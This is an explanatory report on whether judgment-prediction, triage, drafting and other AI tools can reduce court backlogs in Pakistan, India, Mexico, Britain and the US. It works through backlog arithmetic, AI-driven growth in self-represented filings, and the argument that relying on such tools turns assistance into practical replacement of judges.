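# Can Judgment Prediction and Other Decision-Support Tools Reduce Court Backlogs Without Displacing Judges?

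## Court backlogs and the tools proposed to reduce them

A court backlog is the number of cases a court has received but not yet resolved. Some officials count only cases that have passed a set time limit, which gives a smaller number. The usual remedies are more judges, simpler procedure and mediation. In recent years judiciaries and governments have added software that predicts how a case will end, sorts incoming cases, finds the relevant law or drafts rulings. Supporters hope it will help judges get through more cases. Critics answer that judges who rely on it may stop deciding cases themselves, even if the law says the decision is theirs. Evaluating any such tool therefore involves two separate questions, whether it reduced the backlog and whether judges still made the decisions.

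Many of the plans are at an early stage. Pakistan's top judicial policy committee, which the Chief Justice chairs, recently called for expert proposals on AI systems that could make justice faster and cheaper, for example. Malik (2026) reported in *Pakistan Top Court Eyes AI to Speed Up Justice* that the committee had set no timetable or budget and had not estimated how many cases the technology could help resolve.

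### How a case moves, and where it waits

In a civil claim over an unpaid debt, the claimant or a lawyer files papers at the court's registry, where a clerk checks them for defects, collects the fee and gives the case a number. A bailiff or process server then delivers the papers to the defendant. The judge usually cannot go on without this step, called service, and it can delay a case for months if the defendant has moved or is avoiding delivery. After the defendant files a reply, the judge works out what the two sides dispute and sets dates for hearings.

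At the hearings, witnesses testify, lawyers question them, and a typist makes the record or the judge dictates it. If a witness, a lawyer or the judge is missing, the court adjourns and reschedules the case. After closing arguments, the judge researches the law and writes the judgment, with help from law clerks in courts that can afford them. The winner may still need bailiffs to enforce the judgment by seizing money or property, and the loser may appeal. A criminal case instead starts with a police investigation and a prosecutor's charge, so it can stall before it reaches a judge. The Pakistani committee, for instance, also pressed for investigators and prosecutors to finish their reports on time.

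People who know these courts well disagree about which step is the bottleneck. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes Pakistan's trial courts as the main place where delay builds up, because hearings, witness examination and the recording of evidence happen there. India's law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, told parliament in July 2026 that the causes of delay included complicated facts, the nature of the evidence, and how far lawyers, investigators, witnesses and litigants cooperate (Telangana Today, *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts*, 2026). D.Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, said in a November 2026 speech that translation, transcription and checking papers for defects take up most of judges' time (Jagran, *एआई को सौंपें कोर्ट के 'नीरस' काम*, 2026).

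The minister and the former judge were giving informed opinions that did not rest on a time study, but their disagreement matters to anyone buying software. If Chandrachud is right, a good transcription tool would free a lot of judicial time, though it would not reduce delays caused by witnesses who fail to appear.

### Measuring a backlog

A court's *clearance rate* is the number of cases it resolves in a period divided by the number filed in that period. At 100% the backlog stays the same size, and below 100% it grows. In July 2026, more cases were filed in India's Supreme Court than it resolved, and the number pending rose by 1,404 to 95,718, according to Supreme Court Observer's *July 2026* (2026).

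*Disposition time* is the number of pending cases divided by the number resolved in a year, multiplied by 365. It estimates how many days a court would take to clear its pending cases at its current pace if no new ones came in.

The Law & Justice Commission of Pakistan's *3rd Bi-Annual Report* (2024) has enough detail to calculate both for each tier of the country's courts. Its counts cover only January to June 2024, so the last column uses double the number of resolutions as an estimate for the full year.

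| Court | Filed | Resolved | Pending, 30 June 2024 | Clearance rate | Disposition time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 9,135 | 6,943 | 58,479 | 76% | 1,537 days |
| High Courts | 114,299 | 109,039 | 347,173 | 95% | 581 days |
| District courts, all cases | 2,379,819 | 2,429,755 | 1,815,783 | 102% | 136 days |
| District courts, criminal | 1,550,282 | 1,547,459 | 665,499 | 99.8% | 78 days |
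| District courts, civil | 829,537 | 882,297 | 1,150,284 | 106% | 238 days |

The two district rows at the bottom show why one ratio is not enough. Civil judges were reducing their backlog and criminal judges were not, yet the civil backlog would take three times as long to clear because it was much larger relative to the number of cases being resolved.

Disposition time also doesn't show how long a typical case takes, because it gives equal weight to a petty charge that ends at the first hearing and a land dispute that continues after the original parties have died. Resolved cases can also become pending again. In the district courts, the closing stock was 2,691 cases higher than the opening stock plus filings minus resolutions. The Commission attributes such gaps to cases sent back by higher courts, reopened cases, and physical recounts of files.

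### The size of the queue in Pakistan and India

Pakistan's courts had 2,168,293 pending cases on 30 June 2026, according to official figures that Malik reports. District courts held 1,864,909 of them, or 86%. Over the preceding six months, courts received around 2.4 million cases and resolved about 2.46 million, and the number of pending cases nationwide fell by about 54,000.

That fall looks less encouraging for trial courts when compared with the 2024 figures. Between June 2024 and June 2026, the published number of pending cases in the superior courts (the Supreme Court, the High Courts and the Federal Shariat Court, which reviews laws against Islamic principles) dropped from about 406,000 to 303,384. In the district courts, where most people meet a judge, it rose by about 49,000. Recounts or transfers between courts may explain part of this difference.

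India's queue is about 26 times as long. Meghwal's July 2026 total was 5.64 crore, or 56.4 million cases. District and subordinate courts had 49.8 million of these, including 81,275 that were more than thirty years old, according to Bar & Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* (2026). The High Courts had another 80,660 cases of that age. The tier-by-tier counts for the end of 2025 in IANS's *Over 4.76 crore court cases pending across India* (2026) add up to about 54.1 million (the headline figure covers only the district courts), so the backlog grew by about 2.3 million cases in under seven months. By November, Mohanty's *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India* (2026) put the total above 58 million but gave no source.

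India and Pakistan both have very few judges. Mehmood and colleagues report fewer than 2 per 100,000 inhabitants in Pakistan, compared with 8 in Brazil, 22 in the European Union and 30 in England and Wales. Chandrachud's figure for India is 15 per million, or 1.5 per 100,000. Despite similar staffing, the two countries appear to have very different caseloads per judge. Chandrachud put the average for an Indian district judge at about 2,200 cases. The 1,559 judges in Mehmood and colleagues' study were roughly half of Pakistan's trial judges, which implies only about 600 pending cases per judge. The comparison is loose because countries differ in what they count as a case.

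Part of the shortage comes from unfilled posts. Mohanty's article gives two figures for vacancies in India's district courts, more than 7,300 and more than 2,000. The larger is more likely to be correct. Chandrachud's caseload figure implies that about 22,600 district judges are working, so 7,300 vacancies would be about a quarter of all posts, which matches the vacancy rate Mohanty gives for the High Courts and district courts combined.

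AI was a small part of the Law & Justice Commission of Pakistan's long list of remedies for the district courts. The commission recommended filling vacancies, sending more disputes to mediation and fining people who bring baseless suits, and it also suggested using AI to schedule hearings and automate routine tasks. Even these limited uses require digital records. Most Pakistani districts lack comprehensive digital systems, and district courts in Punjab and Sindh still work in overcrowded and rented buildings, according to *The Endless Wait*, an analysis from ISSRA, a research institute at Pakistan's National Defence University.

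### Five functions under one name

The term "AI for courts" may refer to any of five functions, which differ in their inputs, their outputs and who acts on the results.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment prediction | The text of a case, or recorded features such as the type and size of the claim | A likely outcome, often with a probability | A judge, or parties deciding whether to settle |
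| Risk scoring | Facts about a person, such as age, past convictions and missed court dates | A score for future conduct, such as reoffending or failing to appear | A judge deciding on bail, sentence or release |
| Triage | New filings | A category, an urgency ranking or a group of similar cases | Registry staff, and judges who set the hearing list |
| Finding and summarising | A question, a case file, a collection of laws and rulings | Passages, citations or a summary | The judge, clerk or lawyer who reads it |
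| Drafting | Notes, documents and instructions | Text for an order or judgment | The judge who edits and signs it |

People most often confuse judgment prediction with risk scoring, since both can produce a percentage. Judgment prediction estimates what a court will do, while risk scoring estimates what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. Researchers can check a judgment prediction against the court's actual decision. To check a risk score, they have to wait to see what the person does, and a defendant who stays in jail has no opportunity to miss a court date. High accuracy in judgment prediction is not evidence that the outcomes were right, because a program that matches past judgments perfectly also reproduces their mistakes.

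One program can also serve several functions. If a court runs a prediction model on incoming appeals and sends those with poor prospects to a short track, it is also using the model for triage, and a registry clerk acts on the output before any judge has seen the file.

Tools for finding, summarising and drafting mostly use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can answer questions and write. An LLM that answers without consulting sources may invent a ruling. Developers try to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds to base its answer on. JudgeGPT, an assistant that Mehmood and colleagues built for Pakistan's trial judges and tested in a randomised trial, uses this method with Pakistani statutes and case law.

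Courts are also adopting software that fits none of the five, such as transcription and scheduling tools. In the United Kingdom, *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) mapped 45 tools in use or in development in administrative, civil and family justice, and found that most were generative or for internal use. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, says judges there use AI to transcribe, to search emails and files, to check anonymised judgments for combinations of details that would reveal a person's identity, and to check their own drafts for internal contradictions. In the last of these uses, the judge reaches a view and writes it down before the software contributes anything, whereas critics worry about the software coming first.

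### Formal and practical replacement

Formal replacement occurs when a machine's output takes legal effect without a judge's decision, as it would if a system issued binding payment orders by itself. Practical replacement occurs when a judge signs a decision without independently assessing it. Anyone can detect formal replacement by reading the law and the court's procedure, but practical replacement is harder to detect because the judgment looks the same whether or not the judge assessed the case before signing.

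A tool can replace judges in practice without any change in the law, even if a judge still signs every ruling. A district judge with 2,200 pending cases might receive a summary of the file and a draft ruling for each one. To check the draft properly, the judge has to read the file, which is the work the tool was meant to save. A judge who reads only the summary lets the software determine which facts count, and the decision can't take account of anything the summary left out. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when they would have decided correctly without it, a tendency known as automation bias.

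Using these tools need not displace judges. In September 2025 a tax tribunal judge became the first in England and Wales to confirm in a reported decision that they had used Microsoft's Copilot, an LLM assistant. The judge used it to summarise the parties' documents and, according to Sargeant, made all evaluative judgments personally. Judges can also be replaced in practice without a computer, as when a judge signs a clerk's draft unread. It is therefore fair to compare a tool with what overloaded judges already do, which may fall well short of reading every file in full.

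Triage does not fit neatly into either definition. If software ranks a case last and nobody reviews the ranking, the parties may wait years for a hearing. The software has then determined something important to them, the length of their wait, without ruling on their claim and without a judge signing anything.

Chandrachud's rule for Indian courts is that a human must make and sign every decision. A court can easily verify the signature, but verifying that the signatory made the decision is much harder, and few have tried. UK policy and judicial guidance treat human oversight as the main safeguard, but Sargeant found no evaluation of a UK deployment that examined whether the oversight works in practice. Counting how often judges agree with a tool would not show whether they check its output. If the tool is usually right, judges will agree with it most of the time whether or not they check,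 so an evaluation would need to examine the cases where the tool is wrong.

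## Queue arithmetic and filing records: when faster work shortens the wait

Court software could reduce a backlog by encouraging more parties to settle, helping the court take cases in a better order, reducing the time judges need for each decision, or letting the court handle similar cases as a batch. Only the first of these depends on predicting how a case will end.

Parties often fail to settle because both expect to win. Suppose a dismissed worker claims $10,000 and puts the chance of winning at 80%, the employer puts it at 40%, and going to judgment would cost each side $1,000. The worker will not accept less than $7,000, and the employer will not offer more than $5,000. If a credible forecast moved both to 60%, the worker would accept anything above $5,000 and the employer would pay up to $7,000, so they could settle. In *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and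 Woodruff (2018) tested such forecasts in the Mexico City Labor Court, where about 55% of cases settle, compared with 80 to 90% in higher-income countries.

A court can order its list by predicted outcome, or by age, urgency or type, which requires no prediction. Either way, reordering alone changes who waits but generally not how many people wait. Taking short cases first is a partial exception, because it reduces the number pending for a while, but it also makes people with long cases wait longer. If one case needs a day and another needs nine, starting with the short one leaves only one case pending after the first day, but the judge still finishes both on day ten.

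Transcription, legal search, summaries and first drafts can save time on a decision without forecasting its result. Batch handling requires software that recognises when cases raise the same question, but the software doesn't need to predict who will win. If 500 customers challenge the same bank charge, a judge can decide the legal point once and apply it to all of them. The saving ends where the cases differ, so somebody has to notice when a customer signed an earlier version of the contract and the case needs to be considered separately.

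### The stock equation

The size of next year's backlog follows from three numbers:

*pending next year = pending this year + cases filed − cases resolved*

The Mexico City Labor Court, which hears disputes between workers and private employers, is an example of a court that is far behind. According to Sadka and colleagues, it received more than 35,000 cases a year, resolved fewer than 30,000 and had about 100,000 active cases. Rounding those figures gives a clearance rate of 86%, a disposition time of about 1,217 days and a backlog that grew by 5,000 cases a year. The table shows what would happen over five years at different resolution rates if filings stayed at 35,000 a year.

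| Cases resolved per year | Yearly change in backlog | Pending after five years | Disposition time by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (no change) | +5,000 | 125,000 | 1,521 days |
| 31,890 (6.3% more) | +3,110 | 115,550 | 1,323 days |
| 35,000 (16.7% more) | 0 | 100,000 | 1,043 days |
| 45,000 (50% more) | −10,000 | 50,000 | 406 days |

The 6.3% is the increase that Mehmood and colleagues estimated for JudgeGPT in a Pakistani district with a typical number of trained users. It serves here only as an example of a realistic gain. A court that achieved it would resolve 1,890 more cases a year, but its backlog would still grow by 3,110.

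The same percentage increase reduces a backlog far more where courts resolve many cases each year relative to that backlog. Pakistan's district courts resolved more cases in the first half of 2024 than they had pending, but only about 50,000 more than they received. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take about 18 years. If resolutions rose by 6.3% across these courts and filings stayed the same, it would take about four and a half years. The backlog has grown since mid-2024, however.

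British tribunals have fallen behind on appeals against government decisions on matters such as benefits, asylum and special education. They had nearly 330,000 such appeals open in early 2026. In *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) calculated that holding the backlogs at their early 2021 level would have required about 13% more capacity for social security, 21% for special education, and 35% for immigration and asylum. Tribunals could have added that capacity by sitting on more days or hearing more cases per day, and even the 35% increase came to only 0.9 more cases per sitting day. A 6.3% gain would not have been enough in any of the three areas.

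A backlog also shrinks when fewer cases are filed. People refused a British disability benefit must ask the benefits department to reconsider before they can appeal. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that the social security tribunal could have received at least three times as many cases without this step. But 30 to 40% of those who ask for reconsideration are refused again and never appeal. Some presumably had weak claims and others gave up on good ones, but the tribunal's statistics don't distinguish between the two groups.

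### The limit set by a judge's week

If software cut the time judges spend on research and drafting by a quarter, they could handle about 9% more cases. Judges in the Pakistani trial reported spending 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments and 11.5 hours on administration. Cutting research and writing by a quarter would free 4.05 hours. Assuming a 48-hour week, a judge could then do the old week's work in 43.95 hours, so a full week would cover 48 ÷ 43.95 = 1.09 times as many cases.

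The general formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, is:

*gain = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the week × fraction saved) − 1*

A tool cannot save more time than its task takes up. Even if research and writing took no time, the judge could handle at most 51% more cases, and would no longer be doing any of the research or writing. Cutting administration time by a quarter would let the judge handle 6.4% more cases, not far short of the gain from a research assistant. Cutting research and writing time by a quarter as well would raise the gain to about 17%. This is one reason to take routine tools for scheduling and transcription seriously.

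These are upper limits because they assume that every saved hour goes into additional cases and leave out the time needed to check the software's work. If checking takes an hour and a half of the four hours saved, the 9% gain falls to under 6%. An overloaded judge can recover that time by not checking, so pressure to clear cases also makes it more likely that the software will replace the judge in practice.

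### When the bottleneck moves

Saving time on one step resolves more cases only if the other steps can keep up. A court that can hear the evidence in 1,000 cases a year but write only 900 judgments will resolve 900 cases. A tool that speeds up drafting by 20% would raise its writing capacity to 1,080 judgments, but only 1,000 cases would be ready for one. Output would rise by 11%, and further improvements in drafting would add nothing until the court could hold more hearings.

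In Mexico City, a case that did not settle typically needed at least six to eight hearings over several years. Assistants conducted the hearings and the judge ruled on the written record, so a tool that drafted rulings would have saved time only after the years of hearings. Workers who won then had to get the ruling enforced, and in more than half of the past cases that Sadka and colleagues coded, they collected nothing. Employers could avoid paying by transferring assets to another company, declaring bankruptcy or bribing officials. Faster rulings would have improved the court's clearance rate and brought more workers to enforcement sooner, but would not necessarily have helped them collect.

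In 2024–25, British tribunals adjourned about one in five social security hearings and one in four immigration and asylum hearings. An adjournment on the day wastes time that the tribunal cannot give to another case. Software that spotted missing evidence a week earlier might help tribunals resolve more appeals than software that wrote decisions. However, the IFS could not determine how many adjournments come from missing evidence, poor case management or harder cases.

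A queue can move from one institution to another. The Home Office, the ministry that decides British asylum claims, let its backlog build up from 2020 and then worked through it at unprecedented speed from 2023. Many of the people it refused appealed, which added to the queue at the tribunal. The IFS attributes about a third of the upward pressure on asylum appeals to this faster decision-making and most of the rest to growth in asylum claims.

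### AI also makes suing cheaper

The arithmetic so far assumes constant filings. The main economic objection to using AI to reduce backlogs is that litigants can use it too, and can adopt it faster than courts do.

Shah and Levy (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a study of US federal courts. They model a person with a grievance who hires a lawyer, sues alone or does nothing, depending on which offers the best expected result after costs. An LLM that drafts a complaint reduces the work of suing alone, so some people who would have done nothing now sue, and some who would have hired a lawyer represent themselves. Only the first group lengthens the queue, since the second would have sued anyway and changes only the mix of cases. The model also implies that self-representation should grow most in types of case where it was already common, because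 more people there were close to choosing it.

Shah and Levy used records of more than 4.5 million civil cases from fiscal year 2005 onwards, leaving out prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. They matched these cases to 46 million docket entries, which are the court's records of each motion, order and hearing date. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases had a self-represented party, but the share rose quickly after 2023.

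| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022, yearly average | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

A second federal database shows higher shares, about 14% in 2022 and 19.9% in 2025, but a similar rise. Nearly all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, whose number roughly doubled from 19,705 to 39,167 a year, while the number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell.

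Shah and Levy divided 86 federal case categories by how common self-representation had been before 2023 to see which case types grew. Their "simple" group includes civil rights, foreclosure, employment discrimination and consumer credit, and their "complex" group includes patents, product liability and insurance. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one. The federal courts also publish fill-in complaint forms for categories covering about 63% of the simple cases and none of the complex ones.

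The growth was also widespread. In all but six states, the 2025 count exceeded that of every year before AI. Vermont, an extreme case, went from about 45 self-represented cases a year to 1,121 in 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from immigrants asking a judge to order the immigration agency to decide their overdue applications. Online guides explained how to file, and one recommended drafting the petition with Microsoft Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Vermont is too small to account for the national result, but it shows how cheap drafting can produce new cases.

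### What the new cases did to the courts' workload

Self-represented cases filed after 2022 did not take longer than earlier ones. The share that courts resolved within 180 days stayed within its 2015 to 2019 range. The backlog could still have grown, because if twice as many cases arrive and each takes as long as before, about twice as many will be pending at any time.

By the second quarter of 2025, an average self-represented case generated 23.3 docket entries in its first 180 days, 38% more than before AI. Because the number of these cases also grew, their total entries per court rose by 158%. Cases with lawyers on both sides generated 23% more entries, perhaps because lawyers also use LLMs. These figures cover 54 of the 94 federal districts, and those 54 handle about 80% of self-represented cases. Docket entries are a rough measure of work, because a routine notice and an order deciding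 a difficult motion each count as one entry.

Outcomes changed little. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after it, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and clear wins stayed below 1%. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs for stylistic signs of AI, such as even sentence lengths and words AI uses often. The share of freely written complaints with a high score has risen by 13.9 percentage points since ChatGPT's release. High-scoring complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and more of them ended before the defendant had answered.

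The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If about one complaint in seven has a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point, which is hard to see in national totals. Early dismissals matter for the backlog because a case that a judge dismisses at the start usually takes less work than one that goes to trial. But Cohen-Sasson could compare only cases that had already ended, so the results may change as slower cases finish.

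More filings can also bring benefits. Settlements in self-represented cases rose from about 390 to over 900 a quarter in Shah and Levy's data, so more people got something from going to court. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to calling such litigants a burden and points out that filings by people with lawyers rose as well. Those filings account for about 41% of the growth in federal civil cases between the earlier average and 2025. In England and Wales, the Lady Chief Justice told peers that many judges find AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers easier to digest, according to Solicitor News' *Judges find AI-assisted submissions from litigants in person more helpful*. If so, AI may raise the number of filings while reducing the time it takes to read each one.

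### How far AI explains the increase

Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. Everyone gained access to the new models at the same time, so there is no group of courts without AI for comparison. They base their argument on the long stability before the rise, its concentration in form-like cases and a direct test of the documents.

For that test, the researchers drew 200 federal complaints at random from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 66 of the 800 from 2023 on. The yearly share rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026. The sample included complaints filed by lawyers, and self-represented people were under-represented in it, so it may understate their use of AI.

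According to Georgetown Law's critique, the detector may be unreliable because the benchmark supporting it did not cover legal text and other detectors have wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers. The detector's results on pre-2023 complaints largely resolve the concern about false alarms. It flagged only one, even though all were legal documents and some were presumably written by non-native speakers. If it missed any AI text, the true share would be higher than the measured one.

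The critique is stronger on other possible causes. Filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt was growing. By the critic's reading of the same data, the self-represented share also rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis. But debt mostly turns people into defendants, and the growth came from plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson also found that the proportion of self-represented filers with a fee waiver, a sign of low income, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Another possible cause is that federal agencies cut back enforcement in 2025, which left more people to sue for themselves. This fits the type of case better than debt does, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in fiscal year 2024, before the cuts began.

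The timing of the increase doesn't settle the matter either. Cohen-Sasson found no clear jump when ChatGPT appeared, but growth afterwards was faster than the earlier trend by about 0.7 percentage points per quarter. Gradual adoption of AI would produce that pattern, but so would any other cause that built up over the same years. AI very probably contributed to the increase, but nobody can yet say how much of it would have happened anyway.

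Evidence of AI drafting does not show that AI increased filings, because a person who uses AI to write a complaint might have sued without it. AI drafting is also hard to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study in which one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The researchers recalibrated their detectors using filings in which judges had found invented citations, a fairly sure sign of AI. They then estimated that AI had helped to write more than a third of the complaints they examined from 2026, up from almost none in 2022. The figure applies to Santa Clara and San Francisco and leaves out debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), so it does not describe state courts in general.

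### Filing records from other courts

Courts elsewhere have seen similar increases, with weaker evidence about the cause. In England and Wales, people filed 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026 for judicial review, a challenge to the legality of a public body's decision. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) projects 5,260 for the year if the pace holds. That would be 44% more than the 3,647 filed in 2025 (the paper gives 36%, which matches dividing the increase by the average of the two years). The judge in charge of the court suspects that people without lawyers are now filing with AI's help. Guy and Tomlinson suggest checking whether judges are refusing permission to proceed in a larger share of cases, which would be expected if chatbots are generating weak claims.

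The increase in British employment tribunals is larger in absolute terms. Claims rose by 39% in a year, and the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. By the end of June the backlog was about 70,000. Judges have warned that AI adds to the volume and complexity of submissions, but EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) notes that they call their evidence on complexity anecdotal.

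Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 self-represented proceedings to judges in fiscal year 2025–26, up 80% from 477 the year before. The court's figures do not link the increase to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). The increase is also based on a small number of cases and a single year.

AI seems unlikely to explain an earlier increase in US state courts, where civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. Shah and Levy's detector found AI text in only 1% of federal complaints in 2023. In Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts says that administrators do not know whether AI is responsible for the state increase.

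More filings do not always slow a court down. In one reporting period of 2026, claims in the county courts of England and Wales rose by 11% on a year earlier to 571,000 and defended claims rose by 15%, but trials fell by 10% to 12,000, according to Solicitors Journal's *Judicial review claims rise significantly*. Most claims never reach a trial, so new ones may mainly add to the registry's work. The median time to trial had already fallen in late 2025, by 6.4 weeks for small claims and 9.3 weeks for larger ones, according to New Law Journal's *Justice speeds up, according to latest statistics* (2026).

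Tomlinson and Meers (2026), in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, argue that courts need to know how AI brings in cases as well as whether it does. A chatbot might tell people that they have a legal problem, point them to the right tribunal or help them with the forms, and a court's response should depend on which of these is happening. Many hopeless claims would call for better screening, but if people with good claims are learning of their rights, the agencies and companies whose decisions they challenge are the ones that need to act.

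### How much filing growth cancels a gain

A rise in filings cancels a productivity gain when it brings in as many additional cases as the court additionally resolves. As a formula:

*filing growth that cancels the gain = gain in resolutions × clearance rate before the gain*

The Mexico City court has a clearance rate of 86%, so a 5.4% rise in filings is enough to offset a 6.3% gain in resolved cases. Each amounts to 1,890 cases.

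| Gain in resolutions | Extra cases resolved per year | Filing growth that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | 1,890 | 5.4% |
| 9.2% (a quarter less research and writing) | 2,765 | 7.9% |
| 16.7% (enough to stop the backlog growing) | 5,000 | 14.3% |

For a court that starts at 100% clearance, the two percentages are equal. In Shah and Levy's data, US federal civil filings in 2025 were 14.4% above their earlier average, with self-represented cases contributing about 8.4 percentage points of that increase. Such growth would more than cancel a 6.3% gain. Cohen-Sasson found that average quarterly filings rose by only 2.9% over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, which would cancel less than half of the gain. The estimates differ mainly because the first covers only the latest year, while the second is an average that includes the slow start.

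Both comparisons assume that every case takes the same amount of work. If a new self-represented case takes half as much of a judge's time as an average one, filing growth of 8.4% adds only 4.2% to the workload, and a 6.3% gain remains. The early dismissals in Cohen-Sasson's study suggest that new cases may take less work than average, while the additional docket entries in Shah and Levy's suggest that they may take more. Neither study measured judges' hours, the most important figure for this calculation.

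A court gets the gain from a new tool once, unless the tool keeps improving, while filings can grow every year. If a court starts out closing as many cases as it receives, 3% annual growth in filings cancels a 6.3% gain in about two years.

Because Congress rarely creates new federal judgeships, Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI to work faster, or sending simple cases to magistrate judges and special procedures. If the lower courts are already full, they add, a new court may be needed to triage the simplest cases, mostly with AI. The growth in filings thus strengthens the arguments both for giving judges better tools and for letting software make more of the decisions.

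## The argument that assistance turns into replacement

Few critics of court software expect a government to abolish judges. They fear practical replacement, with judges still signing the rulings. They give five reasons, and a court could disprove one without affecting the others:

1. A prediction tells a judge what courts would probably do, which is different from what the law requires.
2. Judges who are short of time adopt what the software suggests, so it replaces judgment most where backlogs are worst.
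3. Software trained on past rulings freezes the law and repeats old mistakes.
4. Parties lose a person who listens to them and answers with reasons they can contest.
5. Once a tool has saved time, governments appoint fewer judges.

### A prediction is not a legal reason

Suppose software predicts that a tenant will lose an eviction case, and 80% of its past predictions of this kind were correct. In *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, Bex and Prakken (2021) argue that this does not show either that most judges would rule against this tenant or that a judge needs a special reason to rule for the tenant.

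The 80% figure was measured on old cases. To apply it to new ones, the judge has to assume that courts still decide on the same grounds, that the mix of cases has not changed, and that the software was right for the right reasons. Even then, the figure describes a group of cases, while the judge has to decide a single one and knows much more about it than the predicted outcome. Bex and Prakken compare this to drawing from the top of an urn in which 80% of the balls are red and 20% are blue. A person who knows only the percentages should expect a red ball, but should expect a blue one after learning that the blue balls went in last and were not mixed in.

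High average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy in the cases where a judge most needs help. If a court has 70 clear cases and 30 hard ones, software that gets all the clear cases right but only 10 of the hard ones is 80% accurate overall, yet wrong in two-thirds of the hard cases. The judge has to study a case to find out whether it is clear or hard, and by then has little use for the prediction.

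Some programs give a separate probability for each case. Bex and Prakken reply that a program can give a high probability to a prediction that turns out to be wrong. That objection is weaker, because developers can check whether predictions rated at 90% are right nine times out of ten. But even a reliable probability reflects only the facts the program was given.

Many people accept that a doctor should consult software that has proved better at recognising skin cancer, but judgment prediction differs from diagnosis. The doctor and the diagnostic software perform the same task, and a microscope can show which was right. A judge decides how a case should be resolved, whereas prediction software estimates what a judge will do, and it counts as accurate even when it correctly predicts a legal mistake. As Bex and Prakken write, "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a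 correct decision." They conclude that judges should not use predictions given without legal reasons in individual cases. If a tool also gives legal reasons, the judge should weigh them as if they came from a law journal and ignore the tool's success rate.

*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) extends the objection to machines that would decide cases themselves. Even if such a machine accurately predicted a good judge's decisions, it would be relying on correlations in legal texts, such as patterns of syntax.

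In a second paper, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken concede that they would have no objection in principle to courts following the software's predictions under two conditions. Research would have to show that judges who always followed the software made fewer mistakes overall than judges who studied every file, and the law would have to give courts the aim of minimising total errors. A bank lends on a similar principle, accepting some unfair refusals to limit its total losses. Bex and Prakken believe, however, that most legal procedure aims at justice in the individual case. A legislature could reasonably choose to minimise total errors for parking fines but put individual justice first in child custody cases.

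Bex and Prakken also doubt that outcome predictors can help courts manage their caseloads, because a court can know who will probably win without knowing how long the case will take. A court that wants better schedules should predict duration. Their argument is only about judges, however, and does not address whether forecasts can help parties settle.

An experiment could show whether the objection matters in practice. Judges would decide cases for which a panel of experts had agreed on the right answer, some with a bare prediction and some without. If the predictions reduced legal errors, even in hard cases, judges would have a good reason to consult them. If judges moved towards the prediction whether it was right or wrong, the objection would stand. In the late 1980s and 1990s, Dutch researchers ran several user studies with civil servants who decided benefit claims using older, rule-based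 software. In 2021 Bex and Prakken found that such studies were rare for newer systems.

### Volokh's case for machine judges

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that a ruling should be judged by its quality, not by the process behind it. On this view, people should accept a program as a judge if it does the job as well as an average judge, just as they should accept a self-driving car that drives as well as an ordinary driver. Volokh proposes a contest in which a program and about ten judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel, perhaps of retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. Lawyers disagree too much about what is correct for there to be an answer key, so whoever persuades the panel most often wins. Testing how well a program decides disputed facts requires a different method, which uses recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers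 know what happened.

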